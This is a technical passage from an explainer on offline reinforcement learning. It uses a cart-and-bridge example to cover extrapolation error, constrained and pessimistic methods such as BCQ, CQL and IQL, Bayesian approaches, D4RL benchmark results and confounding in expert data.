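The second state still leads back to itself, so a real 50-step run would contain one transition out of the first state and 49 out of the second. If the data have those proportions, each fit multiplies $w$ by about 0.995, and the estimate slowly shrinks to the right answer. If the data contain equal numbers of each transition, as in the earlier example, the estimate grows. Whether learning converges can therefore depend on how often each transition appears, even when none is missing.

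This combination of bootstrapping, approximate values and data from a different policy is usually called the "deadly triad". The standard examples are contrived, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* acknowledges. In one variant with data on both states, giving the learner a second adjustable number made the values grow at first and then return to zero. Levine and colleagues cite evidence that Q-learning with high-capacity networks generally converges in practice. The two-state example proves that divergence is possible, but experiments are needed to show how often it happens with neural networks.

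### Why trying the action helps

A cart learning online would correct the estimate of 12 by driving across the bridge. Suppose each crossing moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the score. A safe crossing, which scores 10, lowers the estimate from 12 to 11.8. A collapse, which scores −100, lowers it from 12 to 0.8. After a collapse, the main road looks better, and later updates lower the estimates for earlier steps back to 8. Fujimoto and colleagues compare this to the exploration strategy "optimism in the face of uncertainty", which deliberately favours options that might turn out well.

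(Online learning is less good at correcting underestimates. After one unlucky collapse, the cart might avoid a bridge that holds 99% of the time unless something makes it try again.)

In offline training, no recorded entry has the bridge as its action, so no update ever fits $\hat{Q}(\text{fork}, \text{bridge})$ directly. This estimate changes only as a side effect of fitting other state-action pairs, and those changes don't depend on how strong the bridge is.

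### The Hopper experiments

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters for DDPG, then a leading actor-critic algorithm. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward by hopping forward. They created three datasets and trained a learner on each without letting it collect its own data.

| Dataset | Design | Returns | Value estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | A DDPG program trained for a million steps with a lot of random noise in its actions. A new learner then trained on everything it had stored. | Well below those of the program that collected the data | Highly unstable |
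| Concurrent | Two DDPG programs trained side by side for a million steps on the same growing store of data, but only one of them acted. | Well below the acting program's in every trial | Diverged, while the acting program's stayed stable |
| Imitation | A fully trained DDPG program served as the expert and recorded a million transitions. A new learner then trained on them. | Failed to learn | Diverged rapidly |

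They repeated each experiment five times. To check the value estimates, they started from recorded state-action pairs, ran the learner's current policy to the end of the episode and measured the actual return. The learner never trained on these runs.

The concurrent experiment is the cleanest comparison because both programs used the same algorithm and the same data, and the data were good enough for one of them to learn from. The programs began with different random weights, so they favored different actions. When the acting program overrated an action, it tried the action and stored the result. The other program's overestimates were corrected only if the acting program happened to try something similar.

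The final-buffer result shows that varied data alone is not enough. The new learner did badly even though noise was added to cover a wide range of states and actions.

The imitation experiment is closest to learning from demonstrations. The researchers trained 15 programs and used the best five as experts, so the data showed consistently good hopping. Behaviour cloning, which copies the experts' actions, did better on this dataset than any other method in the study. But DDPG quickly moved to actions the experts never took, because its critic had given them high values. The million transitions contained no evidence against those values, and both the estimates and the policy got worse.

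An expert's consistency is a disadvantage here because a good hopper uses a narrow range of joint movements in each position, and the data don't constrain the critic's estimates for any others. Further support for this explanation comes from BCQ, a method Fujimoto and colleagues built to keep actions close to recorded ones. When they gradually relaxed the limit on how far it could depart from the expert, returns fell and the value estimates became less stable.

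### More data from the same expert

A learner that does badly on a fixed dataset might be overfitting, in which case more data should help. Kumar and colleagues tested this with soft actor-critic, another standard algorithm, on expert data from HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot. The learned policies earned negative returns, while their estimated values were large and positive. More data did not close the gap. A companion article, *Data-driven deep reinforcement learning* (Kumar, 2019), compares runs with 10,000 and 100,000 expert samples and reports that none succeeded.

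Returns improve early in training and then fall sharply, which Levine and colleagues call an "unlearning" effect. This looks like overfitting, but it did not shrink as the dataset grew, although overfitting normally does. Kumar and colleagues attribute it to bootstrapping from actions outside the training data. Another 90,000 samples from the same expert don't fix this because they mostly repeat actions already in the dataset.

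If that diagnosis is right, data from a much worse policy should sometimes be easier to learn from. For several simulated robots, Kumar and colleagues recorded a million transitions from a completely random policy and another million from a near-optimal one. Ordinary actor-critic learning often did well on the random data but failed on the near-optimal data. A random policy gives every action the same probability, so no action is outside its support. Near-optimal data contain few mistakes, so the learner has little evidence that other actions are worse.

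Fujimoto and colleagues found something similar on two easy tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm. DDPG learned both from just 5,000 random steps. Random actions can cover tasks this small, so the result doesn't mean random data would teach a robot to hop well.

This evidence is fairly consistent, though the final-buffer result is harder to explain. DDPG failed on that dataset even though it was noisy and varied, while ordinary learning often succeeded on the random data of Kumar and colleagues. Some of the difference may arise because their baseline was TD3, which limits overestimation by using the lower of two value estimates in its targets.

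Ordinary value learning also works on some real datasets. Levine and colleagues mention QT-Opt, a Q-learning system that learned to grasp objects from camera images using about 500,000 logged attempts, though further practice on the robot improved it considerably. Failure is a serious risk when the data are narrow, but it does not happen with every fixed dataset.

### Longer horizons and larger models

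Papers from 2026 still describe the problem similarly. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that unfamiliar next actions tend to have larger estimation errors, which accumulate over the updates. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) extends the warning to actions that appear only rarely in the data.

These errors have more chances to add up in longer tasks. Without discounting, a single overestimate at the fork reaches the start of the route at its original size, however long the route is. But if some untried action looks 0.5 points better than the recorded one at every step, each step adds 0.5 to the value it passes back. The start is then overvalued by 25 points on a 50-step route and by 250 on a 500-step route.

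Discounting limits the total error but can still leave it large. If each pass adds an error of at most $\delta$ everywhere, the inequality above bounds the total error by $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\delta$ when $\gamma = 0.99$ and $1{,}000\delta$ when $\gamma = 0.999$. Kumar and colleagues also bound how far the final policy can fall short of the best one, with a multiplier of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, which rises from 9,900 to 999,000 between the same two values of $\gamma$. These worst-case limits show why long horizons are risky, but they don't predict how much a particular system will lose.

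The effect of model size is less clear. The networks in the Hopper experiments were small, mostly with two hidden layers of 400 and 300 units. A larger network can represent more value functions, so it is less likely to force one value to be a fixed multiple of another, as with $w$ and $2w$. But it can fit all 5,000 of the cart's recorded steps perfectly while giving the shortcut a value of 7, 12 or 500. Making the network larger adds no information about the bridge, though training a large model on other data might.

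Researchers now apply value learning to large robot models that turn camera images and written instructions into actions. *VGAS* (2026), which works with such models, describes a common method of choosing an action by drawing several candidates from a model of the recorded behaviour and taking the one the critic scores highest. The candidates are mostly familiar actions, so the critic's errors should be smaller. But drawing more candidates also gives the critic more chances to overrate one, so the selection problem remains.

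## Staying close to the data: constraints, pessimism and learned models

An inflated estimate for the shortcut raises the training targets for earlier steps and makes the finished policy turn onto the bridge. Offline RL methods differ in how they prevent this. Some restrict the policy to familiar actions, some lower the estimates of unfamiliar ones, and some never use those estimates. Others learn a model of the world and subtract points wherever its predictions are unreliable.

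### Restricting the choice of action

Fujimoto and colleagues followed their Hopper experiments with a method called batch-constrained Q-learning, or BCQ. In its simplest form, it changes only the set of actions that the maximum in the target covers:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a' \,:\, (s',a') \in \mathcal{D}} \hat{Q}(s',a').$$

At the fork, the record contains only the main road, so the target is 8 even if the network's estimate for the bridge is 12. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if every action has a predictable result and the record consists of whole runs, the learned policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state.

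Exact steering angles rarely repeat, so for continuous actions BCQ needs a looser test of familiarity:

1. A generative network learns to produce actions like those recorded in a given state.
2. It proposes several actions for the current state.
3. Another network shifts each proposal by at most a fixed amount, towards a higher estimated value.
4. BCQ takes the proposal with the highest Q-value.

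BCQ is close to behaviour cloning when it uses one proposal and no shift, and it becomes ordinary Q-learning when proposals and shifts are unlimited. In one test, the researchers made an expert act at random 30% of the time and added noise to its other actions. From 100,000 of these transitions, BCQ learned a policy that did much better than the noisy expert.

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace the generative network with one extra term. Their method, TD3+BC, trains the actor to maximise

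$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\lambda\, \hat{Q}(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s) - a)^2\right], \qquad \lambda = \frac{2.5}{\text{average } |\hat{Q}|}.$$

The first term favours actions with a high estimated value, and the second penalises distance from the recorded action. Dividing the first term by the average Q-value keeps the two in proportion regardless of the scale of the rewards.

This penalty discourages unfamiliar actions without forbidding them. Suppose steering runs from −1 to 1, the main road needs −0.5 and the bridge needs 0.5. The penalty for turning onto the bridge is 1. If the average estimate is 8, $\lambda$ is about 0.31, so the bridge's 4 extra points are worth 1.25 and the bridge scores higher. If the two branches needed −1 and 1, the penalty would be 4 and the main road would score higher, although the bridge's strength plays no part in either result.

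### Matching frequencies or staying within the support

A different driver chooses the left-hand road in 90 of 100 runs and the right-hand road in the other 10. The left always scores 8 and the right always scores 10. A policy that matches the driver's frequencies scores 8.2 on average, while one that only has to stay within the driver's support can always go right and score 10.

The simple form of BCQ imposes a support constraint, so it can choose a rare action as freely as a common one. TD3+BC pulls the policy towards every recorded action, and more strongly towards common ones. If left is a steering value of −0.5 and right is 0.5, the cloning term alone is smallest at the average recorded action, −0.4, which may put the cart on the verge. *GEM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this fault in policies that can represent only one cluster of actions. When the data contain two good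 options, such a policy may choose an action in between that has little support.

The weakness of a support constraint is that one lucky entry can be enough to allow an action. If the record contained a single safe crossing, simple BCQ would assign the bridge a value of 10 and send every cart across. When the data come from one consistent expert, the distinction disappears because each state has only one recorded action.

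### Lowering the estimates

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, change the critic instead of the policy. Their method, CQL, adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\min_Q\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[(Q(s,a) - \text{target})^2\right].$$

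The penalty lowers the values of actions that the learned policy favours and raises the values of recorded ones. For an action with some data, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \text{target} - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right).$$

A policy that always takes the right-hand road uses it ten times as often as the driver did, so its estimate is $10 - 9\alpha$. When $\alpha$ exceeds 0.2, this estimate is below the driver's average of 8.2, even though the right-hand road is better. With a large $\alpha$, CQL therefore behaves much like a method that matches frequencies. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes this link exact by identifying the underestimate with the Pearson chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how far two sets of frequencies differ. It also shows that CQL performs worse on two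 walking and running tasks as the share of random data mixed with expert data rises.

For the bridge, $\pi_\beta$ is zero, so no recorded target keeps the estimate from falling. In a common version of CQL, the downward push on each action is proportional to the exponential of its Q-value. With estimates of 12 for the bridge and 8 for the main road, the bridge receives 98% of the push. Once its estimate has fallen to 4, it receives only 2%. The estimate ends up well below 8 regardless of the bridge's true strength.

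Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough $\alpha$, the estimated value of the policy is below its true value. This holds on average over the policy's actions, but the estimates for individual recorded actions may still be too high. For simplicity, the proof assumes that every action has a nonzero probability in the data, so it doesn't cover the bridge.

### Learning only from recorded actions

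Bootstrapping from the expert's recorded next action keeps the 12 out of the targets, but it only estimates the expert's own value. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, move that estimate towards the best recorded action without evaluating any others. Their method, IQL, uses a statistic called an expectile:

$$m_\tau = \arg\min_m\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,|\tau - \mathbb{1}(x < m)|\,(x - m)^2\right].$$

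Values above $m$ get weight $\tau$, and values below it get weight $1 - \tau$. At $\tau = 0.5$, the expectile is the ordinary mean. For the driver with two roads, it is 8.2 at $\tau = 0.5$, 9 at 0.9 and 9.8 at 0.99, and it approaches 10 as $\tau$ approaches 1. IQL then works as follows:

1. Fit a state value $V(s)$ to the $\tau$-expectile of $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ over the recorded actions.
2. Fit $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ to $r + \gamma V(s')$ with ordinary squared error, and alternate with step 1.
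3. Train a policy by behaviour cloning, giving each recorded action the weight $\exp(\eta(\hat{Q} - V))$.

Keeping the first two steps separate stops IQL from overvaluing an action because of a lucky outcome. A road that scores 0 or 16 with equal probability is worth 8 on average, but the 0.9-expectile of its scores is 14.4. Step 2 averages over the random outcomes first, so step 1 compares actions by their average scores.

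In step 3, $\eta$ controls how closely the policy follows the driver. With $V = 9$, the policy goes right 45% of the time at $\eta = 1$ and 98% at $\eta = 3$.

At the fork, the only recorded value is 8, so every expectile is 8. The network may still assign 12 to the bridge, but the algorithm never uses that number in a target or a weight. The drawback is that $V$ cannot exceed the value of the best action within the support, as Kostrikov and colleagues prove. A high $\tau$ also makes $V$ depend more on noisy estimates, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes 0.7 as a setting that balances these concerns.

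### Charging for an unreliable model

All the methods so far train on recorded states. A learned model can also generate states that the expert never visited. Typically, several neural networks learn to predict the next state and reward from the recorded data, and a policy trains partly on runs simulated with these networks.

The policy will exploit any mistake in the model that makes an action look good, so these methods also estimate the model's uncertainty $U(s,a)$. MOPO, which Tianhe Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, reduces each imagined reward:

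$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = \hat{r}(s,a) - \lambda\, U(s,a).$$

MOReL, which Rahul Kidambi and colleagues introduced the same year, distinguishes more sharply between known and unknown state-action pairs. It treats a pair as unknown if the networks' predictions differ by more than a threshold. An imagined run that reaches an unknown pair goes to a halting state with a large negative reward.

These penalties work only if the networks' predictions differ where they are wrong. Suppose five networks predict scores of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 for the bridge. The mean is 12 and the standard deviation is 1.4. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 10.6, which still beats the main road, while subtracting five standard deviations leaves 4.9. But similar networks trained on the same record may predict similar scores for a bridge even if the record has no data on it.

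Rashidinejad and colleagues cite evidence that model-based methods do better on random data and policy constraints do better on near-expert data. Random behaviour gives a model more varied transitions to learn from.

### A pessimistic choice at the fork

The simplest form of pessimism subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the evidence grows. The result is a lower confidence bound, a value that the truth probably exceeds. Suppose the penalty is 20 divided by the square root of the number of examples, counting at least one. With 100 examples of the main road and none of the shortcut,

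$$\text{main road: } 8 - \frac{20}{\sqrt{100}} = 6, \qquad \text{shortcut: } 12 - \frac{20}{\sqrt{1}} = -8.$$

The cart takes the main road. It would make the same choice if the bridge were sound, because the record and the estimates would be the same, and it would then give up 2 points on every run. No policy can guarantee a worst-case shortfall below about 1.96, by the earlier argument with two possible worlds, so the main road's shortfall of 2 is close to the best available guarantee.

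The penalty can be too small. This rule would still choose the shortcut if the estimate for it were above 26, and a network could produce such an estimate. A standard 95% bound for scores between −100 and 10 would replace the 20 with about 135. For actions with no data, proofs use a penalty at least as large as the range of possible values, so no estimate within that range can lead the rule to choose them.

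### How quickly the error falls

Lower-confidence-bound learning chooses the action with the highest lower bound. To see why the best action's own data matter most, suppose every bound is valid:

1. The chosen action's true value is at least its lower bound.
2. That bound is at least as high as the best action's lower bound, or the learner would have chosen the best action.
3. The best action's lower bound is below its true value by at most about twice its penalty.

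The shortfall is therefore at most about twice the best action's penalty, however badly the data cover the other actions. In a single repeated choice, the best action appears about $N/C^*$ times in $N$ samples, where $C^*$ is the concentrability coefficient. Its penalty is inversely proportional to the square root of that count, so the shortfall is of order $\sqrt{C^*/N}$.

Near-expert data allow faster learning. In a well-recorded state, the expert's action has a small penalty and any other action has a large one, so the learner rarely chooses wrongly. Most of the remaining risk comes from states missing from the data. A state that occurs with probability $p$ is missing from $N$ samples with probability $(1-p)^N$, so it contributes at most about $1/(eN)$ to the chance of meeting an unrecorded state. With $S$ states, the total is at most about $S/(eN)$, which is about 0.4% for 50 states and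 5,000 samples.

The table gives the results of Rashidinejad and colleagues, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last column is a lower limit on the worst-case error of any method.

| Problem | $C^*$ | Pessimistic method | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One repeated choice | Below 2 | $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ | Falls exponentially with $N$ |
| One repeated choice | 2 or more | $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ | $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ |
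| One choice in each of several states | Any | $\sqrt{S(C^*-1)/N} + S/N$ | Same |
| Markov decision process | Below $1 + 1/N$ | $\dfrac{S}{(1-\gamma)^4N}$ | $\dfrac{S}{(1-\gamma)^2N}$ |
| Markov decision process | $1 + 1/N$ or more | $\sqrt{\dfrac{SC^*}{(1-\gamma)^5N}}$ | $\sqrt{\dfrac{S(C^*-1)}{(1-\gamma)^3N}} + \dfrac{S}{(1-\gamma)^2N}$ |

Four times as much data cuts the near-expert error to a quarter, but the other error only to half. For full decision processes, the fast rate applies to a very narrow range. With 5,000 samples, $C^*$ must be below 1.0002, which means the data must be almost purely optimal. The horizon factors are also large. With 50 states and $\gamma = 0.98$, the near-expert formula gives an error bound of 62,500, although no policy could earn more than 50 if each reward is at most 1. These results describe how error falls as data grow, but they give no useful guarantee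 for a record as small as the cart's.

The first row shows a case where pessimism is not optimal. When $C^*$ is below 2, the best action makes up more than half the expected data, so a learner can ignore rewards and pick the most common action. If the best action's share is 75%, the chance that it is not the most common action in 100 samples is less than one in a million. A pessimistic learner compares rewards, so it may choose a rarer action that happened to do well.

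But counting actions works only if the learner knows that the best one is in the majority. When $C^*$ is 2 or more, the most common action may be a bad one. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that a pessimistic learner cannot achieve the best rate in both ranges of $C^*$ without knowing which one applies. With several states, this disadvantage no longer affects the overall rate, because no method can avoid the $S/N$ error from states missing from the data.

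### Counting departures and generating data

Most penalties apply at every step. *Budgeting Counterfactual for Offline RL* proposes a method called BCOL, which instead limits how many times a policy may depart from the behaviour policy during a run. Its Q-function includes the remaining budget $b$. When $b$ is above zero, the target is

$$r + \gamma \max\left\{\max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a',b-1),\;\; \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi_\beta}\left[\hat{Q}(s',a',b)\right]\right\}.$$

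The first option uses one departure to take the action with the highest value, and the second follows the behaviour policy and leaves the budget unchanged. When $b$ reaches zero, only the second is available. The learner can therefore keep its departures for the steps where they seem to matter most, and the limit still holds when the policy runs.

A budget also limits how much small errors can add up. In the earlier example, an overestimate of 0.5 points at every step added up to 25 over the route, but with a budget of three departures the total is at most 1.5. In BCOL's experiments on simulated walking and running robots, cloning with one well-chosen departure worked surprisingly well. But one departure is enough to reach the bridge, and a learner that values the bridge at 12 would use its budget there. The method limits how often the policy extrapolates, but not how much harm a single mistake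 can do.

Another approach fills gaps in the data with generated examples. Sun, He and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Imitation Learning with Variational Counterfactual Reasoning*, start with a few expert runs and many runs of unknown quality. A network infers hidden circumstances from an expert transition and combines them with a state and action from the other runs to generate a new next state. A policy trained to imitate the expert then supplies an action for that state, and the researchers add the new state and action to the expert data.

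The generated state is correct only if the model has correctly identified the hidden circumstances, which requires an extra observed variable, and the remaining noise is additive. The clone supplies the action, which is correct only if the clone can already predict what the expert would do in that state. If the clone's training data include no recoveries from the verge, the actions it generates add no evidence about how to recover.

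Cho, How and Sun (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Adaptation in Offline RL*, use physics to justify going beyond the data. They give the model a causal graph, which records facts such as force changing velocity, and block any links the graph rules out. A density check discards predictions that are improbable under the model. On simulated robots, their method rivalled online learning. These tasks suit the approach because the same laws of motion apply throughout. At the bridge, a graph could show that weight affects whether it collapses, but someone would still have to supply the weight it can bear.

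### Keeping several worlds in play

Robust versions of conservative methods choose the policy with the best worst-case performance across the environments consistent with the data. In September 2026, Ni and colleagues argued that this is the wrong default for a policy that will keep adapting after training. If offline learning gives an untried action almost no probability, later adaptation may never reveal that the action is good. Ni and colleagues want policies that have a memory of what has happened, try uncertain options and correct their own mistakes.

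They propose Bayesian offline RL as one way to get there. It assigns a probability to each environment $\mathcal{M}$ that fits the record and maximises the average return:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})}\left[J(\pi; \mathcal{M})\right].$$

The policy can use the history of its current interaction to act differently once it has evidence about which environment it is in, without any change to the network's weights.

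*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) shows the benefit of a Bayesian policy with two slot machines. The data cover only the first, which has a 50% chance of paying 1 each round. A conservative policy with a large enough uncertainty penalty plays that machine for all 100 rounds. The Bayesian policy tries the second machine and then settles on the better one. It does slightly worse than the conservative policy if the second machine is poor and much better if it is good. In a simpler version, suppose the second machine is equally likely to always pay 1 or never pay. Trying it once and then choosing the better machine gives an average total of 74.75, compared with 50 for staying with the first.

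The same reasoning applies to the bridge if it either always holds or always fails. The table shows how likely the bridge must be to hold for a test crossing on the first run to be worthwhile.

| Planned runs | If the cart can keep driving after a collapse | If a collapse ends all future runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| 10 | 84.4% | 90.0% |
| 100 | 35.1% | 81.8% |
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 80.2% |

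When many runs lie ahead and failures are recoverable, refusing to try an untested action can be a worse mistake than trying it. If the first failure is permanent, the prospect of future runs is a much weaker reason to try. This reasoning also adds up gains and losses across runs, which is hard to defend when each run is a different patient. A conservative designer can reply that an adaptive policy still makes the first mistake it learns from, and in such settings that mistake may be the one that matters. Ni and colleagues accept that conservatism suits high-stakes uses and that adaptive policies may still need some of it.

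The probability is also hard to obtain. For the bridge, it cannot be estimated from the record, though it might be from an engineer's report. In practice, Bayesian methods often use the spread of predictions across a set of neural networks, and that spread may depend more on the networks' design than on any knowledge about bridges.

NEUBAY, the algorithm that Ni, Derman and colleagues built on this principle, trains 100 such networks. It uses one of them throughout each imagined run, so the policy can learn to infer which world it is in. It has no penalty, so it relies on long imagined runs to control overestimation. The uncertain value estimate at the end of a run is weighted by only $\gamma^H$ after $H$ steps, which at $\gamma = 0.99$ is 0.53 for 64 steps and 0.006 for 512. The run stops early if the networks' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the dataset. When the researchers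 cut runs off sooner, values became badly inflated and scores often fell close to zero.

NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. A single consistent expert also produces narrow data, so the narrow-coverage results are less encouraging for learning from demonstrations. On one narrow Hopper dataset, adding a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106, although strong penalties usually hurt performance.

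### Benchmark scores in 2025 and 2026

Most of these comparisons use D4RL, a public collection of datasets on which a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. Wang, Wang and colleagues compiled the following averages in March 2026. The first column covers nine datasets from simulated walking, running and hopping robots. The second covers six in which a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze, often by combining parts of different runs.

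| Method | Walking, running and hopping | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 76.5 | 19.3 |
| CQL | 78.3 | 50.7 |
| IQL | 81.6 | 57.2 |
| GEM | 89.7 | 66.3 |
| ReBRAC | 89.7 | 78.4 |
| EDAC | 92.9 | 0.0 |
| FQL | Not given | 83.5 |

ReBRAC is a refinement of TD3+BC that also penalises unfamiliar actions in the critic. EDAC, which takes the lowest estimate from a varied group of critics, leads the first column but fails completely in the mazes, so a single overall ranking would be misleading. FQL combines a critic with a generative policy that can represent several distinct ways of acting.

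GEM starts from IQL-style training but changes how the policy chooses actions when deployed. It generates up to 1,024 candidate actions and scores each by a lower confidence bound from several critics and by how typical the action is of the data. When Wang, Wang and colleagues removed the typicality term, the policy chose poorly supported actions more often. Removing the confidence bound could lower returns even without a sharp rise in unsupported actions. Support and pessimism therefore correct different errors, since a critic can also be wrong about an action that is common in the data.

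Model-based methods have improved too. On the twelve D4RL walking, running and hopping datasets that Ni, Derman and colleagues used, MOPO averages 70.3, NEUBAY 80.1 and VIPO, a newer conservative method, 83.6. In the mazes, NEUBAY averages 28.8, while the best other model-based method averages 64.9. The researchers tuned NEUBAY's settings by running policies in the real test environment, which is common on these benchmarks, but a hospital with only a fixed set of records could not do that.

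Average scores can also hide unreliable behaviour. When Fujimoto and Gu ran each trained policy for ten episodes, the worst episode often scored far below the average for every offline method they tested, including their own. Policies trained online with TD3 varied much less.

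## When the expert knew something the learner cannot see

With enough recorded crossings, the learner can normally estimate how often the bridge holds. But if the expert checked something before each crossing and the record leaves it out, the crossings are not a fair sample.

*Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Bo and Zhang, 2026) illustrates the problem with a windy corridor. A short route to the goal runs beside a strip of lava, and a longer route avoids it. The expert feels the wind, but the learner never observes it. On the short route, the expert moves forward when it is safe and otherwise waits.

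In a one-step version, suppose the wind is favourable 60% of the time, and moving forward in an unfavourable wind always ends in the lava. The expert moves forward only in a favourable wind, so every forward move in the record succeeds. A learner that always moves forward succeeds 60% of the time.

Methods that keep a policy near its data don't prevent this mistake. Moving forward is common in the data, so a support constraint allows it and a penalty based on the number of examples is small. A million more runs would only make the learner more confident in the 100% figure. Copying the expert also fails, because a clone that moves forward 60% of the time and waits 40% of the time matches how often the expert does each but can't match when, so 40% of its forward moves end in the lava.

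### Seeing an action and choosing it

The wind is a confounder, an unrecorded factor that influenced both the expert's action and its outcome. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a medical example, in which a doctor chooses a treatment partly on clinical intuition that is not recorded in the patient's chart. The bias can go in either direction. If doctors give a drug mainly to patients who look frail, the drug will seem worse than it is.

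With a confounder, what followed when the expert chose $a$, $P(s' \mid s, a)$, can differ from what follows when someone sets the action to $a$, $P(s' \mid s, do(a))$. In the corridor,

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{forward}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{goal} \mid do(\text{forward})) = 0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.6.$$

Seeing the expert move forward is evidence that the wind is favourable, but the learner's own decision to move forward is not.

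The two probabilities agree when the policy that produced the data and the learned policy act on the same observations, a condition Schulte and Poupart call observation-equivalence. A program that learns from its own actions meets this condition automatically, because it cannot act on information it doesn't have.

In their hockey example, a fit player scores on half of all shots from close range, an injured player never scores, and half of the players are injured. Players shoot only when fit, and the coach can see a player's position but not an injury. If the coach orders a shot from close range, the chance of scoring is therefore only 1/4. If a player near the goal passed instead of shooting, the coach can infer an injury, so the chance that a shot would have scored is 0.

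### The worst case for the corridor

The record still limits how bad moving forward can be. We can split the cases by what the expert did:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid do(\text{forward})) = P(\text{forward}) \times 1 + P(\text{wait}) \times x = 0.6 + 0.4x.$$

Here $x$ is the chance that moving forward would have succeeded in the cases where the expert waited. The record has no data on $x$, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so the success rate lies between 0.6 and 1.0. These limits are called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. More runs would make the estimate of 0.6 more precise but would not narrow the range.

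The true value is at the bottom of the range because the expert waited only when moving forward was fatal. If the expert had waited for reasons unrelated to danger, the true value would be 1.0 and the record would look the same.

The range can change the learner's decision. In the full corridor, the short route takes about 13 steps and the long one about 39. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the learner knows the long route is safe. The long route is worth 0.68. The short route is worth 0.88 if we take the record at face value, but only 0.53 if moving forward succeeds 60% of the time. A learner that uses the lower bound takes the long route, which is the right choice here.

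### Simulating the expert's hesitation

The unknown $x$ answers a what-if question about times when the expert did something else. Huang and colleagues define a general version, the counterfactual transition:

$$\mathcal{T}(s, a, a', s') = P(S'_a = s' \mid S = s, A = a').$$

This is the probability that action $a$ would have led to state $s'$, given that the expert in fact chose $a'$. When $a = a'$, the record supplies the answer. When they differ, it doesn't. Averaging over the expert's choices gives the probability that the learner needs:

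$$P(s' \mid s, do(a)) = \sum_{a'} \mathcal{T}(s, a, a', s')\, P(a' \mid s).$$

Huang and colleagues prove that a value computed from the least favourable transitions consistent with the recorded data is never higher than the true value. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds a similar worst-case bound into the Bellman equation for Q-learning.

Their method, CauCRL, approximates this worst case with neural networks:

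1. One model learns how often the expert chose each action in each state.
2. Another learns $\mathcal{T}$. It fits the recorded next states when the two actions match, and leans towards states that non-expert behaviour reached, such as the lava, when they differ.
3. The program simulates runs. At each step, the learner picks an action, the first model draws one that the expert might have picked, and the second model supplies the next state.
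4. A critic learns from the simulated runs which actions are likely to lead to the goal. The policy then improves against the critic, and the program simulates new runs.

In the one-step corridor, the simulated expert waits 40% of the time. If the learner moves forward then, it ends up in the lava, so its simulated success rate is the correct 60%.

Continuous actions need a further assumption. The expert picks any exact steering angle with probability zero, so the learner's action never quite matches and the worst-case range becomes 0 to 1. Huang and colleagues assume that outcomes change gradually with both actions:

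$$W\big(\mathcal{T}(s,a,a',\cdot),\; P(\cdot \mid s, x)\big) \le L\, d(a,a').$$

$W$ measures the distance between two distributions of next states, $x$ is an action between $a$ and $a'$, $d$ is the distance between the actions, and $L$ is a constant. The assumption is that if the learner steers almost as the expert did, the result must be close to a recorded one. We can't test this assumption from the record, and it fails if a slight change in the expert's steering reflects a large change in the wind.

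The table compares CauCRL with standard contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains its critic on the recorded futures instead of simulated ones. The figures are average success rates over five training runs.

| Task | Hidden hazard | Standard method | CauCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windy Corridor | A fatal south wind, with a 10% chance at each step, at six exposed cells | 51.3% | 91.9% |
| PointMaze | Three swamp cells, each active 30% of the time | 34.7% | 100% |
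| AntMaze | Two rockfall zones, each active in 40% of runs | 62.9% | 81.5% |

In the first two tasks, the standard method did about as well as chance. An agent that crosses six cells with a 10% risk at each succeeds about 53% of the time, and one that crosses three swamp cells succeeds about 34% of the time. CauCRL took the safe route in every test run of both tasks.

CauCRL also learned from more than expert demonstrations. In Windy Corridor, its transition model used 1,000 runs by a random policy. In AntMaze, it used 300 runs in which the researchers overrode the expert's decision to wait and a rock then hit the robot. The standard method did not train on either set. PointMaze is a fairer comparison because both methods had the full dataset, including 1,451 runs that got stuck in the swamp.

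Prior knowledge also mattered. The expert took the safe route in only 48 of 1,000 Windy Corridor runs, so a strict worst-case bound would give the first move onto that route a success rate below 5%, making the shortcut look better. CauCRL's corridor model avoids this by treating turns as fully predictable and allowing a move to end only near its expected cell.

### Limiting the hidden influence

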